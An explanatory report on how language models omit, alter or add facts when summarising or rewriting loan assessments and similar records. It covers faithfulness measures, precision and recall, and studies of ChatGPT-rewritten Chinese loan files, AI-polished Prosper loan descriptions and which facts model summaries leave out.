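# How language models lose and distort information when they rewrite or summarise factual records

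## What a loan assessment records and how a rewrite can change it

A large language model is a computer program, trained on very large amounts of text, that produces text in response to written instructions. Banks have begun to use these models on their lending files. A model can condense a long assessment of a borrower, restate it in a standard format, or draft a memo for the credit committee to discuss. The people who decide on the loan may then read the new text instead of the original. In this report, the document the model receives is the source record, and any version the model makes from it is a rewrite.

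The use of generative AI in credit assessment is spreading. Every institution surveyed by IACPM, an association of credit portfolio managers, and the consultancy McKinsey (2025) was testing generative AI in credit, and synthesising information for credit decisions and drafting memos were among the most common uses. *Responsible Innovation with GenA.I. in the Banking Industry* (2025), by the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, the territory's banking regulator, describes trials at ten banks under its supervision. In the highlighted results, the time needed to process a memo fell from one day to about five minutes, and users rated over 70% of the AI-generated credit assessment outputs as valuable references, although that rating doesn't show whether the outputs matched the source records. *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026), an article in the trade publication PYMNTS,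 describes banks that let AI score borrowers and draft loan memos, often without updating their own rules.

### Who writes the assessment and who reads it

Very small businesses often lack a credit history and reliable accounts. A loan officer therefore usually visits the business, checks the application against what they see there, and writes up the findings, as Wu, Dong and colleagues explain in *Unleashing the power of text for credit default prediction* (2025). At the Chinese bank they studied, the write-up typically covers an overall impression of the borrower, their intention to repay, and their assets and liabilities. An underwriter, the employee who approves or rejects the loan, reads it alongside the application, the financial data and any credit history.

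The people who read a loan assessment are often not the people who wrote it. In the commercial lending that *Managers versus Machines* (2022) examines, a loan manager sets the final risk rating, not the loan officer who found the deal. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks in the United States. Its handbook for examiners, *Lending and Loan Portfolio Risk Management* (2026), lists many other readers: individual approvers, joint approvers and committees, then independent credit reviewers, internal auditors and the examiners themselves. Few of these people will have met the borrower, so they depend on the file.

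The same handbook reproduces the federal standards for that file. Loan documents should identify the loan's purpose and source of repayment, and assess whether the borrower can repay on time. Before committing to lend, the bank should consider the borrower's finances, any collateral, the financial responsibility of any guarantor (a person who promises to pay if the borrower does not), and the borrower's "character and willingness to repay". Only some of this information can be recorded as figures.

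### Hard and soft information

Economists who study banking call the part of a loan assessment that can be expressed in numbers hard information, and the rest soft information. Liberti and Petersen (2018), in *Information*, place the two at the ends of a continuum. Hard information, such as a record of bills paid on time, is almost always numerical and means the same thing to people who did not collect it. Soft information is usually text, and its meaning depends on who gathered it and in what circumstances. A lender can produce a payment record but cannot fully document a borrower's honesty. Scoring honesty from one to five does not solve the problem, because two officers may give the same borrower different scores.

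Wu and colleagues print one assessment, translated from Chinese and with its amounts masked, in which hard and soft information appear side by side. The officer writes that the borrower has good relationships with peers, cooperated with the investigation and understands the consequences of default. The officer then reports several late credit card payments, attributes them to the borrower being busy with work, and notes a reduced credit rating. Approximate values for cash, receivables and stock follow. To judge how worrying the late payments are, a reader needs both the hard information that they occurred and the soft information about why.

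Liberti and Petersen point out that a loan committee has limited time for each decision and needs a shortened file. They also argue that replacing soft information with hard information always loses something, citing American credit agencies of the nineteenth century. These agencies collected facts and rumours about merchants, published two scores for each, and kept the detailed reports at their offices for subscribers who paid extra. The detailed reports predicted business failures better than the scores did. Filomeni, Udell and Zazzaro (2016) consider it unsettled how far better technology can overcome such losses. Even a prose rewrite that doesn't turn a loan officer's impression into a score can remove the circumstances that made the impression meaningful.

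### How a model produces a rewrite, and what each task allows

A language model generates a rewrite one word, or piece of a word, at a time. At each step, it calculates how probable each possible next word or piece is, given the instructions, the source record and the text generated so far, then selects one and adds it to the text. Operators can adjust how much chance enters the selection through a setting called temperature. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority explains that at a temperature of zero, the model consistently selects the most probable word. This makes the output more repeatable, but the most probable word can still be wrong. Even a figure such as an income of $60,000 is generated this way rather than copied from the source record. It will usually match the record, because the record makes that figure very probable, but no step in the process compares the two.

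Whether a difference between the two texts counts as an error depends on the task. A paraphrase should change only the wording, without dropping or adding facts. A summary may drop facts, but it should keep those the reader needs for the decision at hand, and it may not add any. Extraction pulls named items, such as income or credit rating, into fixed fields. It may leave out anything that wasn't requested, but each value it returns must match the source record. An analysis may add conclusions, provided that they follow from the record and the reader can tell them from the officer's findings.

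A paraphrase of the Chinese assessment has to keep the late card payments, the explanation for them and the lower rating. A short summary could perhaps leave out the explanation, but hardly the payments. If the only field is "credit rating", extraction returns a single letter. An analysis might add that a borrower too busy to pay a card bill could also miss a loan instalment, which is a reasonable inference but not something the officer wrote. Wu and colleagues combined two of these tasks when they asked ChatGPT to "summarise and analyse" the factors for and against repayment. New material in the output of such a mixed task is not an error in itself, so a grader has to check whether the record supports it.

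### Faithfulness and truth

Faithfulness is agreement between a rewrite and its source record. It differs from truth because the record may be wrong or incomplete. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) separated the two in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, a study of one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles. They counted a passage as hallucinated if the article did not support it, but not if it paraphrased the article or could be inferred from it. They called a hallucination intrinsic if it misrepresented material in the article and extrinsic if it added material from outside it.

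An extrinsic hallucination can be true. One model, summarising an article about a London mayoral election, correctly added the year "2016", which the article did not give. Maynez and colleagues were willing to accept such additions if they improved the summary and agreed with both the article and background knowledge. Few did, since more than 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations from the models of the time were wrong. There is still disagreement over whether true additions count as hallucinations. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority uses "hallucination" for plausible statements that are factually incorrect or fabricated, so a correct "2016" would not obviously qualify. The term "unsupported addition" avoids this ambiguity because it covers any statement that the source record does not support, whether true or false.

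There is good reason to prefer the stricter standard for a loan file. If a rewrite states that a shop has traded for twelve years, the underwriter will assume that the officer checked this. Even if the statement is correct, the underwriter has relied on a check that nobody made.

Even a faithful rewrite repeats the mistakes in its source record, whether the record contains soft or hard information. Campbell (2018), in *Making Sense of Soft Information*, found that using soft information at a large US credit union led to worse loans when officers were busy, before weekends, and around national holidays. Hard information can mislead too. Liberti and Petersen cite research on a bank whose loan officers kept entering new values into the scoring system until it approved the loan.

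### An invented record and its rewrite

In this invented example, a loan officer's assessment contains ten facts. The applicant requests $24,000 to buy stock. The applicant has a verified income of $60,000 a year and unverified side income of about $8,000. Debt payments come to $1,900 a month. The applicant made two late card payments in 2025 and blames a hospital stay for them. Income may fall if the main customer leaves. The officer recommends approval only with a guarantor.

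A model then summarises the record in one sentence: "Applicant seeks $24,000 for stock, earns $68,000, pays $1,900 monthly on debts, has a strong repayment history and is recommended for approval."

| Fact in the source record | Outcome in the rewrite | Type of error |
|---|---|---|
| Request for $24,000 | Kept | None |
| Purpose: to buy stock | Kept | None |
| Verified income of $60,000 a year | Replaced by $68,000 | Altered figure |
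| Side income of about $8,000 | Merged into the $68,000 | Omission; certainty distortion |
| Side income is unverified | Missing | Omission; certainty distortion |
| Debt payments of $1,900 a month | Kept | None |
| Two late card payments in 2025 | Missing; "strong repayment history" in their place | Omission; unsupported addition |
| Applicant blames a hospital stay | Missing | Omission |
| Income may fall if the main customer leaves | Missing | Omission |
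| Approval only with a guarantor | "Recommended for approval" | Omission of a condition; certainty distortion |

The income figure is the least obvious of these errors because $60,000 and $8,000 do add up to $68,000. But the officer verified only the $60,000 and gave the $8,000 as an approximation. "About" and "unverified" are hedges, words that limit how certain a statement is. Without them, an unchecked estimate looks like established income, and any rule that compares debts with income will count it. This is a certainty distortion, a change in how certain a statement sounds when only the wording was meant to change.

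"Strong repayment history" is an unsupported addition. Maynez and colleagues would call it intrinsic, because the record covers repayment and the rewrite misrepresents it. A claim that the shop had traded for twelve years would have been extrinsic. An underwriter who knows the file could catch either one, but someone who has only the rewrite would find the repayment claim harder to notice, because a summary of a loan assessment would normally mention repayment.

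The rewrite drops the condition on the officer's recommendation. "Only with a guarantor" is a context fact, one that tells the reader how to interpret another fact, and without it the recommendation appears unconditional. The hospital stay is also a context fact. Keeping the two late payments but omitting this explanation would have hurt the applicant by making them look worse than they did in the officer's assessment. Stating the hospital stay as the cause would also have been an error, because it would have presented the applicant's own account as an established fact.

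### Precision and recall

Two fractions measure how well a rewrite matches its source record. Both come from the testing of classification systems, where precision is the share of the items a system picks out that it was right to pick, and recall is the share of the items it should have found that it did find. For a rewrite they become:

Precision = supported claims in the rewrite ÷ all claims in the rewrite

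Recall = source facts kept in the rewrite ÷ all facts in the source record

The invented rewrite makes six claims, about the amount, the purpose, the income, the debt payments, the repayment history and the recommendation. The source record supports the claims about the amount, the purpose and the debt payments, so precision is 3/6, or 50%. The rewrite keeps only those three of the ten source facts, so recall is 3/10, or 30%.

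Both results depend on how the grader splits the text into atomic facts (single claims that can be checked on their own) and how strictly the grader matches them. A grader who treats "unverified side income of about $8,000" as one fact finds nine facts in the record, and recall rises to 3/9. A lenient grader might accept "recommended for approval" as a match, which would raise precision to 4/6. Scores from different studies are comparable only if the rules for splitting and matching are similar, whether people or programs do the counting.

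A rewrite can score well on precision and badly on recall, or the reverse. "Applicant seeks $24,000 to buy stock" makes two claims, both supported, so its precision is 100% and its recall is 20%. A long rewrite that repeated all ten facts and added ten invented claims would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 50%. Analysts often combine the two measures into an F1 score, which is twice their product divided by their sum. The long rewrite scores highest despite its ten invented claims, with 0.67 against 0.38 for the original example and 0.33 for the short rewrite.

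A text can also mislead despite having high precision. For example, a rewrite might read, "Applicant seeks $24,000 for stock, has a verified income of $60,000 a year and pays $1,900 a month on debts." All four claims are correct, so precision is 100%. But the rewrite omits the late payments, the dependence on one customer and the need for a guarantor, and only the recall of 40% reflects these omissions.

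Precision and recall give every fact equal weight. Suppose the officer recommended approval only with a guarantor, and a rewrite reproduced the other nine facts exactly but ended with "the officer recommends approval". It would score 90% on both measures, yet an underwriter who trusted it could approve the loan without a guarantor.

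## Studies of loan texts rewritten by language models

Wu and colleagues had a language model rewrite the assessments of 2,460 loans, then tested whether the original or rewritten assessments better predicted default. A national Chinese bank made the loans to very small businesses between December 2008 and July 2009. The loans averaged about ¥90,000 and ran for one to eight months. Borrowers repaid 2,400 of them and defaulted on 60, meaning they fell 90 days behind on a payment.

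The researchers used the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI released on 13 February 2023. They entered each assessment on the ChatGPT website in a new conversation, so that one borrower's details could not affect the next rewrite. In the prompt, they wrote, "The bank plans to lend to this borrower." They then asked for the factors for and against repayment under separate headings and set no limit on length.

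This wording probably influenced the results. ChatGPT had to fill both headings for every borrower, even if the officer had recorded nothing alarming or little good. Telling the model that the bank planned to lend may also have encouraged favourable readings, but Wu and colleagues did not test the prompt without that sentence.

### The printed examples

Wu and colleagues print two assessments with their rewrites, one for a borrower who defaulted and one for a borrower who repaid.

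| Borrower | Officer's assessment | ChatGPT's rewrite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defaulted | Receivables match what the borrower stated | "A large amount of receivables", which may hurt cash flow | A successful check disappears and a risk replaces it |
| Defaulted | No obvious factors affect willingness to repay | The borrower has "the willingness and ability to repay" | Unsupported addition of ability |
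| Defaulted | Being busy with work caused the late card payments | The borrower "indicates" being busy with work | The officer's explanation becomes the borrower's claim |
| Defaulted | Marketing experience and some knowledge of the industry | Missing | Omission |
| Defaulted | No matching statement | "Stable social status and some resources" | Possible unsupported addition |
| Repaid | The officer "cautiously" records the value of the stock | Conservative estimates may mean that the stock does not cover the loan | A safeguard becomes a risk |
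| Repaid | Most receivables are due within a month | Missing | Omission |
| Repaid | A credit card balance, without comment | The balance, followed by possible "financial strain" | A neutral fact becomes a risk |

The clearest error is in the stock valuation. An officer who values stock conservatively picks a low figure, so the stock is probably worth at least that much. The rewrite presents this caution as a sign that the stock may be worth less. The change from willingness to ability also matters, because a borrower can intend to repay and still run out of cash.

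The line about late payments is harder to judge. The officer writes that the borrower's busy schedule caused them, but that explanation probably came from the borrower. The rewrite attributes it to the borrower, which departs from the source record but may describe the evidence more accurately.

The two headings may explain some of these changes. The assessment of the borrower who repaid contains almost nothing unfavourable, yet the prompt required reasons for default. ChatGPT used the card balance and the cautious valuation, which were among the few items it could present as risks.

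These examples are translated extracts with the amounts masked, so the receivables may really have been large, and the "stable social status" may come from a part of the assessment that Wu and colleagues did not print. They also did not check the other rewrites claim by claim, so the study gives no error rate. Even a low rate could affect many files. *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (Luo, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tested model-written investment memos and found that company filings contradicted only 1–2% of claims, but that about four in ten memos contained at least one contradicted claim.

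### Length, similarity and vocabulary

Overall, the average length rose from 209 words to 355. Officers had written less about borrowers who later defaulted (164 words on average) than about those who repaid (210 words), but ChatGPT's versions were longer for defaulters (406 words) than for those who repaid (354 words). The rewrites for defaulters were about two and a half times as long as the originals, which suggests that they contained the larger share of material from the model.

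Wu and colleagues also measured how similar each rewrite was to its source record. They converted both texts into lists of numbers and calculated their cosine similarity, a score that approaches 1 as the lists become more alike. When they used BERT, a language model from Google, to produce the lists, the average score was 0.772 for defaulters and 0.828 for other borrowers. Wu and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT may have some ability to tell the two groups apart in advance. A simpler explanation is that the defaulters' assessments were shorter and ChatGPT added more to them. Similarity is a poor measure of faithfulness, since changing an income from $60,000 to $68,000 would barely affect the score.

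The researchers compared vocabulary using a Chinese version of Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, a dictionary that sorts words into categories. The table gives each category as a share of all words.

| Word category | Repaid loans: officer → ChatGPT | Defaulted loans: officer → ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 1.3% → 0.8% | 1.2% → 0.8% |
| Tentative words | 0.5% → 2.3% | 0.7% → 3.0% |
| Negative emotion | 1.0% → 2.7% | 1.0% → 2.9% |
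| Risk | 0.7% → 1.4% | 0.8% → 1.5% |
| Focus on the future | 0.7% → 2.3% | 0.8% → 2.4% |

ChatGPT's rewrites are longer than the originals, so their lower share of number words does not mean that it dropped figures. Multiplying the shares by the average lengths gives about 2.7 number words in an officer's assessment of a repaid loan and 2.8 in its rewrite. These averages do not show whether the rewrites kept the same figures, and in the printed examples they did not keep several.

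Tentative words increased even after allowing for length, from about one per text to eight for repaid loans and twelve for defaulted ones. In the printed examples, words such as "may" appear mostly in predictions that ChatGPT added, for example that receivables may affect future cash flow, so they do not necessarily make the officer's findings sound less certain.

The two versions differed significantly in 64 of the 72 word categories for repaid loans, but in only 36 for defaulted loans. Wu and colleagues conclude that the two versions were less alike for repaid loans, which conflicts with their similarity scores. The higher count for repaid loans is probably due to sample size, because a test can detect much smaller differences with 2,400 repaid loans than with 60 defaulted ones.

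### Two measures of predictive accuracy

Wu and colleagues tested the texts on computer programs, not on underwriters. They converted each text into numbers by four methods and trained a small neural network to estimate the borrower's probability of default. Some versions of the network used only text, while others also used 18 items of structured data, such as the loan amount and the age of the business.

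They scored the predictions in several ways, and two of the scores support opposite conclusions. AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a program ranks borrowers overall. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter receives a higher risk score than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

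PRAUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, focuses on the defaulters. At any point in a list of borrowers ranked from highest to lowest predicted risk, precision is the share of borrowers so far who defaulted, and recall is the share of all defaulters found so far. PRAUC averages precision over all levels of recall, so defaulters ranked near the top raise it most. Random guessing gives a score close to the overall default rate, about 0.024 here.

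The scores can disagree. For example, suppose 2 of 100 borrowers default. Program A ranks those two 1st and 80th, while program B ranks them 20th and 21st.

| Program | Ranks of the two defaulters | AUC | PRAUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 80 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| B | 20 and 21 | 0.81 | 0.07 |

Program B has the better AUC because it ranks both defaulters above most of the borrowers who repaid. Program A has the better PRAUC because the borrower it ranks first defaulted. A bank that can refuse only one applicant should use A, and a bank that can refuse 25 should use B.

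The rewritten loan texts produced the same pattern. These are the results for text alone:

| Method of converting text | AUC: officer → ChatGPT | PRAUC: officer → ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| LDA, which groups words into topics | 0.572 → 0.651 | 0.195 → 0.042 |
| fastText, which represents individual words | 0.544 → 0.629 | 0.190 → 0.083 |
| Ada-002, an OpenAI model that represents whole texts | 0.618 → 0.670 | 0.237 → 0.151 |
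| BERT, which takes the surrounding words into account | 0.629 → 0.660 | 0.205 → 0.083 |

Rewriting raised AUC and lowered PRAUC with all four methods. Wu and colleagues attributed this difference to where the defaulters ranked. With BERT on text alone, rewriting moved the average defaulter up from 271st to 244th among the 738 test loans. But the program using the officers' texts placed more defaulters at the very top, though it ranked many others too low.

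### Softer warnings about the riskiest borrowers

Wu and colleagues estimated how these rankings would affect the bank's profits. They used BERT with text and structured data, and assumed the bank would lose 90% of the amount due on each default. They then removed borrowers one at a time, starting with the highest predicted risk.

The officers' texts gave higher profits for roughly the first 70 rejections. After that, the rewrites did better, and their advantage peaked at over ¥200,000 when the bank rejected 350 to 380 borrowers. The bank would gain about the same amount by refusing two more defaulters with average loans and accepting two reliable borrowers in their place. However, it would have to reject about half of all applicants to reach this peak.

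With either text, profits were highest when the bank rejected fewer than 20 borrowers, and in that range the officers' original texts yielded more profit than the rewrites. Wu and colleagues consider 70 to 165 rejections more realistic. At 165, the bank would have identified 54% of defaulters with the rewrites and 48% with the originals.

Their explanation is that ChatGPT may soften language about the riskiest borrowers, generalise concerns about them and highlight their good points. The printed examples fit this account. The officer credited the borrower who repaid with "a strong willingness to repay", but wrote only that there was nothing obvious that might affect the defaulter's willingness. In the rewrite, the defaulter "has the willingness and ability to repay". The rewrite removes the officer's weaker wording, which an underwriter could read as a sign of doubt.

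The rewrites contain more words about risk and negative emotion than the originals, which complicates the explanation. ChatGPT generally added warnings rather than removing them, and it added them to almost everyone's file, in similar proportions for borrowers who repaid and borrowers who defaulted. This may have made serious warnings harder to distinguish.

Wu and colleagues also looked for the most influential words by removing words from a text and recording how the predicted risk changed. In the officers' assessments, the 15 most influential words, including "honest" and "good", all lowered the predicted risk. The absence of praise may therefore have been informative, and a prompt that demands favourable factors for every borrower would tend to add praise where the officer had given none.

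The section of the rewrite on possible causes of default was more useful for prediction than the section on repayment. BERT reached an AUC of 0.668 with the default section alone, against 0.610 with the repayment section alone. Placing the default section first raised AUC to 0.683. Order mattered because BERT can process only a limited length of text, so it missed the end of about 4% of the rewrites. Even in this order, PRAUC reached only 0.107, about half the score for the officers' texts.

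Using the officers' texts and the rewrites together gave the best results. With BERT and structured data, AUC was 0.667 for the officers' texts, 0.710 for the rewrites and 0.738 for both. PRAUC, in the same order, was 0.203, 0.099 and 0.253. Each version seems to have contained useful information that the program could not get from the other, which is a reason to keep using the source record alongside the rewrite.

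Wu and colleagues got mixed results when they repeated the rewriting with three other language models, GPT-4 and the Chinese models ChatGLM2 and Baichuan2. When BERT used only the text, GPT-4's rewrites raised AUC to 0.693, while the Chinese models' rewrites scored slightly below the officers' texts. PRAUC was lower for these rewrites than for the originals in 23 of 24 comparisons. All of these models date from 2023 and are far less capable than those of late 2026, so the size of the effects may have changed.

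### Eighteen defaulters in the test

Wu and colleagues set aside 30% of the loans for testing and kept the share of defaulters the same in both parts. The test set of 738 loans therefore contained only about 18 defaulters. When 165 loans are rejected, finding 54% of the defaulters rather than 48% means finding one more person.

The reported confidence intervals do not reflect this. When BERT used only the text of the rewrites, the AUC was 0.660, with an interval of 0.659 to 0.662. The researchers ran each experiment five times and drew 1,000 random resamples of the test results each time, which produced 5,000 scores. The interval is for the average of those scores, so drawing more resamples would narrow it even if the data included no more defaulters.

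A standard formula by Hanley and McNeil estimates the uncertainty from the number of borrowers. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, use it in their own study of credit scoring. If A is the AUC, D the number of defaulters and N the number of borrowers who repaid, then:

Variance = [A(1 − A) + (D − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (N − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] ÷ (D × N)

where Q₁ = A ÷ (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² ÷ (1 + A)

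With A = 0.66, D = 18 and N = 720, the standard error (the square root of the variance) is about 0.07, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.52 to 0.80. The gain of 0.031 over the officers' texts is less than half the standard error. Both sets of texts describe the same borrowers, so the errors in their scores partly cancel in the comparison. But the gain would be statistically significant only if those errors had a correlation of about 0.97 or more.

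PRAUC is just as sensitive to individual borrowers. With 18 defaulters, ranking one of them first contributes about 0.056 to the score, so changes in the ranking of two or three people could account for the fall from 0.205 to 0.083. The same fall appeared with different text methods and language models, but those tests used the same borrowers, so they do not independently confirm it.

The comparison with structured data also depends on the program. The neural network achieved an AUC of 0.616 from structured data alone. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, achieved 0.694 from the same data. This was higher than the neural network's AUC even when the network also used the officers' texts. Adding text helps less, and less consistently, when the program already predicts better from structured data alone.

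The study gives some evidence that a rewrite can improve the overall ranking of borrowers while weakening the signals about the riskiest ones. The study is too small to show how large either effect is, and a larger test would need many more defaults as well as more loans.

### When borrowers rewrite their own applications

*Writing Quality and Soft Information in the GenAI Age* (Cong, Guo and colleagues, 2024, last revised January 2026) estimates what would happen if borrowers used language models. It draws on 231,144 loan requests posted between April 2007 and October 2008 on Prosper, a US website where individuals lent money to each other. Lenders saw credit data and a description written by the borrower. They funded 19,484 of the requests, and 35.3% of the funded loans defaulted.

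The researchers used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to rewrite the descriptions. They told it to improve clarity, emphasise anything helpful to lenders, make the reason for the loan compelling and make the borrower sound trustworthy. These instructions called for persuasion, unlike those in the Chinese study, which called for analysis. The researchers varied the instructions at random to reduce the influence of any one wording.

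The printed examples include changes of fact as well as tone. One borrower planned to lend the borrowed money to other Prosper users and wanted to see the results of "my lending efforts". The rewrite changes this to "my borrowing ventures" and omits the borrower's statement that they would probably repay early. Another rewrite describes a monthly income of $3,700 as "allowing for ample liquidity", a conclusion that the income alone cannot support.

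On average the rewritten descriptions were 18% longer and had 65% fewer spelling and grammar errors per word. They were harder to read by the index Cong and colleagues used, which estimates the years of education a reader needs. It rose from 10.6 to 15.7, which they report as a 49% improvement in readability.

Online raters still preferred the rewritten loan descriptions. They scored them 2.3 points higher for writing quality on a ten-point scale and were more willing to lend, by 1.5 points. There were only ten raters, according to slides that Cong, Guo and colleagues (2026) presented in Singapore. The raters did not need investment experience and saw the descriptions without the credit data.

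The rest of the study combines historical records with simulation:

| Part of the study | Basis |
|---|---|
| Loan requests and funding decisions | Observed in 2007–08 |
| Repayment of funded loans | Observed |
| Preference for rewritten descriptions | Observed among ten raters |
| Rewritten descriptions | Generated by GPT-4o-mini |
| Repayment of loans that nobody funded | Inferred by a statistical model |
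| Lenders' decisions and returns after rewriting | Simulated |
| Borrowers' use of language models | Simulated |

To simulate lenders, the researchers trained a program to predict repayment from credit data and descriptions. Repayment is known only for funded loans, which lenders did not choose at random, so the researchers corrected statistically for this selection. They measured soft information by how much the program's results improved when it received the descriptions as well as the credit data. This measure counts only soft information that helps predict repayment.

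| Scenario | AUC | Annual return on selected loans | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit data only | 0.741 | 14.4% | Not reported |
| Credit data and original descriptions | 0.750 | 23.9% | 6.8% |
| Rewritten descriptions, lenders do not adapt | 0.742 | 14.5% | 15.1% |
| Rewritten descriptions, lenders adapt | 0.750 | 20.6% | 12.2% |

A false positive is a loan that the program predicts will be repaid but that defaults. When borrowers used the model and lenders did not adapt, the false positive rate more than doubled, and the descriptions became almost useless for prediction. Cong and colleagues suggest that this happened because the texts had become too similar. Within every credit grade, the rewritten descriptions resembled each other more than the originals did.

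Some of this loss may come from the style of the new texts, because the program had learned from unedited writing. The scenario in which lenders adapt deals with this problem by training the program on rewrites. The return then recovers to 20.6%, about 14% below the original level. The slides give a reduction of about 15%.

In this scenario, AUC recovers completely but the return does not. AUC covers the whole ranking, while the return covers only the 1,000 loans that the program rates as most profitable. In the Chinese study too, the overall ranking held up better than the selection at one end of the list. A lender that checks only AUC could miss a loss among the loans that its decisions depend on most.

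### Can lenders adapt?

Cong and colleagues attribute the recovery to a greater reliance on hard information. That can't be the full explanation if their baseline is right, because credit data alone produced a return of only 14.4%. But the baseline is doubtful because it comes from a different type of program from the one that processed the descriptions. The gain of 9.5 percentage points from the original texts therefore combines the value of the text with the advantage of a better program. In the researchers' tests of conventional programs, adding text raised returns by only 1.0 to 4.8 points.

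Adapting also helps only lenders who learn from repayment. The researchers simulated a second group of lenders, who copied the funding decisions of 2007–08. These lenders earned 6.2% with the original descriptions, 5.2% with rewrites, and 2.1% after retraining on rewrites. Adapting therefore lowered their returns further, although Cong and colleagues write that it more or less restores the earlier position for lenders without advanced tools.

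In the simulation, nearly every borrower is more likely to get funded if they use the model, whatever other borrowers do. If it costs nothing, everyone uses it. Lenders then earn lower returns than before, as the last row of the table shows, and no individual borrower gains by going back to unedited writing.

How well these results describe human lenders is uncertain. Hwang (2026), in *Discussion of "Writing Quality and Soft Information in the GenAI Age"*, questions whether the program's decisions match theirs and suggests asking people to judge credit data and descriptions together. He adds that readers often prefer AI-written text when they don't know its origin, but trust it less once they suspect AI wrote it. The estimated returns also rely on inferred outcomes for loans that nobody funded. Prosper no longer uses borrowers' descriptions, so lenders there could not repeat the experiment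 today.

### Generated explanations of credit scores

*Interpretable LLMs for Credit Risk* (2025), a review of 60 studies, calls for more research on how well these models resist hallucinations. In some newer work, a model generates text from a credit score rather than an officer's assessment. Pratama and Tseng built a scoring system on a public dataset of 32,581 consumer loan applications, then had phi-2, a small Microsoft model, explain individual scores in two or three sentences.

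The source record was a short list of facts about the applicant and the score, including the four factors that had influenced the score most, each marked as raising or lowering the risk. The prompt required phi-2 to name at least three factors and use no numbers, and random sampling was turned off. In one case that Pratama and Tseng checked, phi-2 still described three factors as increasing the risk when the scoring system had counted them as reducing it.

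An applicant who received that explanation might try to correct the things that had helped their application. Pratama and Tseng link the error to instability in the scoring system's explanations of its decisions, in which the same factor could raise the risk for one applicant and lower it for another. That may make the rewrite harder, but the list phi-2 received included the direction of each factor for this applicant. The case shows that a rewrite can reverse the meaning of hard information even when the source record is only a few lines long, though one case from a small model is not enough to estimate how often this happens.

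## Which facts summaries leave out

A summary has to leave out some of the facts in its source record. If there is room for only four of the ten facts in the invented loan assessment, there are 210 possible selections. Each has a precision of 100% and a recall of 40%, but some would serve an underwriter well and others would be dangerous. An instruction such as "summarise this assessment" doesn't specify which facts the underwriter needs, so the model selects facts using a ranking of importance that it learned in training, mostly from texts written for other readers.

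### What models treat as important

Trienes and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, inferred how models rank facts by importance by asking for summaries of different lengths. They assumed that the least important facts would disappear first as the summaries got shorter. They had 13 models, from Llama 2 to GPT-4o, summarise documents in 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words. The documents were 200 abstracts of clinical trials, 185 related-work sections from papers on language technology, 106 discussion sections from astrophysics papers and 90 meeting transcripts.

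GPT-4o wrote questions that each type of document usually answers, such as which treatment a trial tested. Another model found the answers in each document and split them into atomic facts. A checking program then recorded which of these facts each summary supported. If an answer contained six facts and the summary supported three, the question scored 0.5.

Even ten-word summaries included the subject of a trial and the condition it treated. Summaries shorter than 100 words mostly left out the study design and the statistical significance of the results. How often a topic came up in a type of document did not determine how readily summaries included it. For example, only 26% of the trial abstracts reported adverse effects, but the summaries of that 26% mentioned them fairly consistently.

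When a model summarised the same document five times, it also chose mostly the same facts each time. Its choices agreed at about 0.75 to 0.80, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Running a model again will therefore mostly reproduce the same omissions.

Trienes and colleagues then asked 18 specialists to rate the importance of each question from 1 to 5. Some of the ratings differed sharply from the models' behaviour, shown here on the same scale:

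| Question | Type of document | Importance in model summaries | Specialists' rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant statistical results | Clinical trials | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| Results of treatment and control groups compared | Clinical trials | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Implications and recommendations | Clinical trials | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Broader context of the study | Astrophysics | 4.6 | 2.4 |
| Limitations of the study | Astrophysics | 1.1 | 2.3 |

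The physicians wanted the results and preferred to draw the implications themselves. This study did not test loan files, but if models treat them the same way, a summary would keep the officer's recommendation and leave out the figures behind it.

Across all documents, the correlation between the models' rankings and the specialists' averaged 0.24, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, reached 0.35. These numbers are hard to interpret because selecting text at random gave 0.22. The comparison used the 200-word summaries, and the trial abstracts averaged only 290 words, so the models had little to leave out. The specialists also disagreed with each other, especially in astrophysics, where the correlation between their rankings was 0.16.

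The meeting transcripts are a better test of which facts models select because they averaged almost 11,000 words. On these transcripts, four of the models reached correlations of 0.51 to 0.59 with the specialists, close to the 0.60 between the specialists themselves. The evidence for a mismatch between models and specialists is therefore stronger for technical documents than for meetings.

Asking a model what it considers important does not reliably predict what it will omit. The models' stated ratings had an average correlation of only 0.33 with their own summaries. In the astrophysics example, the stated rating for limitations was 3.6, compared with 1.1 in the summaries. A bank would have to examine a model's summaries to find out what it omits.

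### Length, position and repetition

Customer service calls, like loan files, mix exact details with impressions of people. In *Spot the BlindSpots*, Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2025) analysed 20 models' summaries of 2,500 real calls. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. The three researchers work for Observe.AI, which sells software to call centres.

GPT-4o labelled every turn in the calls and every statement in the summaries by features that need interpretation, such as topic, sentiment and politeness. The speaker of each turn came from the data stored with the call, and its position from the order of the turns. The researchers defined coverage as the share of label types in a call that appeared at least once in its summary. It averaged 80.7%, but varied widely between features:

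| Feature | Average coverage |
|---|---|
| Speaker | 98.1% |
| Position in the call | 97.9% |
| Topic | 77.5% |
| Actions by the agent | 67.5% |
| Repetition | 61.6% |
| Types of named detail, such as case numbers | 53.7% |

Mayilvaghanan and colleagues conclude from the last figure that summaries omit nearly half of all named details. However, coverage counts types of detail, not individual details. If a call contains three amounts and one account number, a summary that gives only one amount covers half the types but only a quarter of the details.

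Shorter summaries generally covered less. The average summary was about one twenty-fourth the length of its call, and the correlation between compression and coverage was −0.62. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite wrote the shortest summaries and had the lowest coverage, at 78.0%. But the smallest Llama model wrote the longest summaries and covered only 79.8%, slightly below average.

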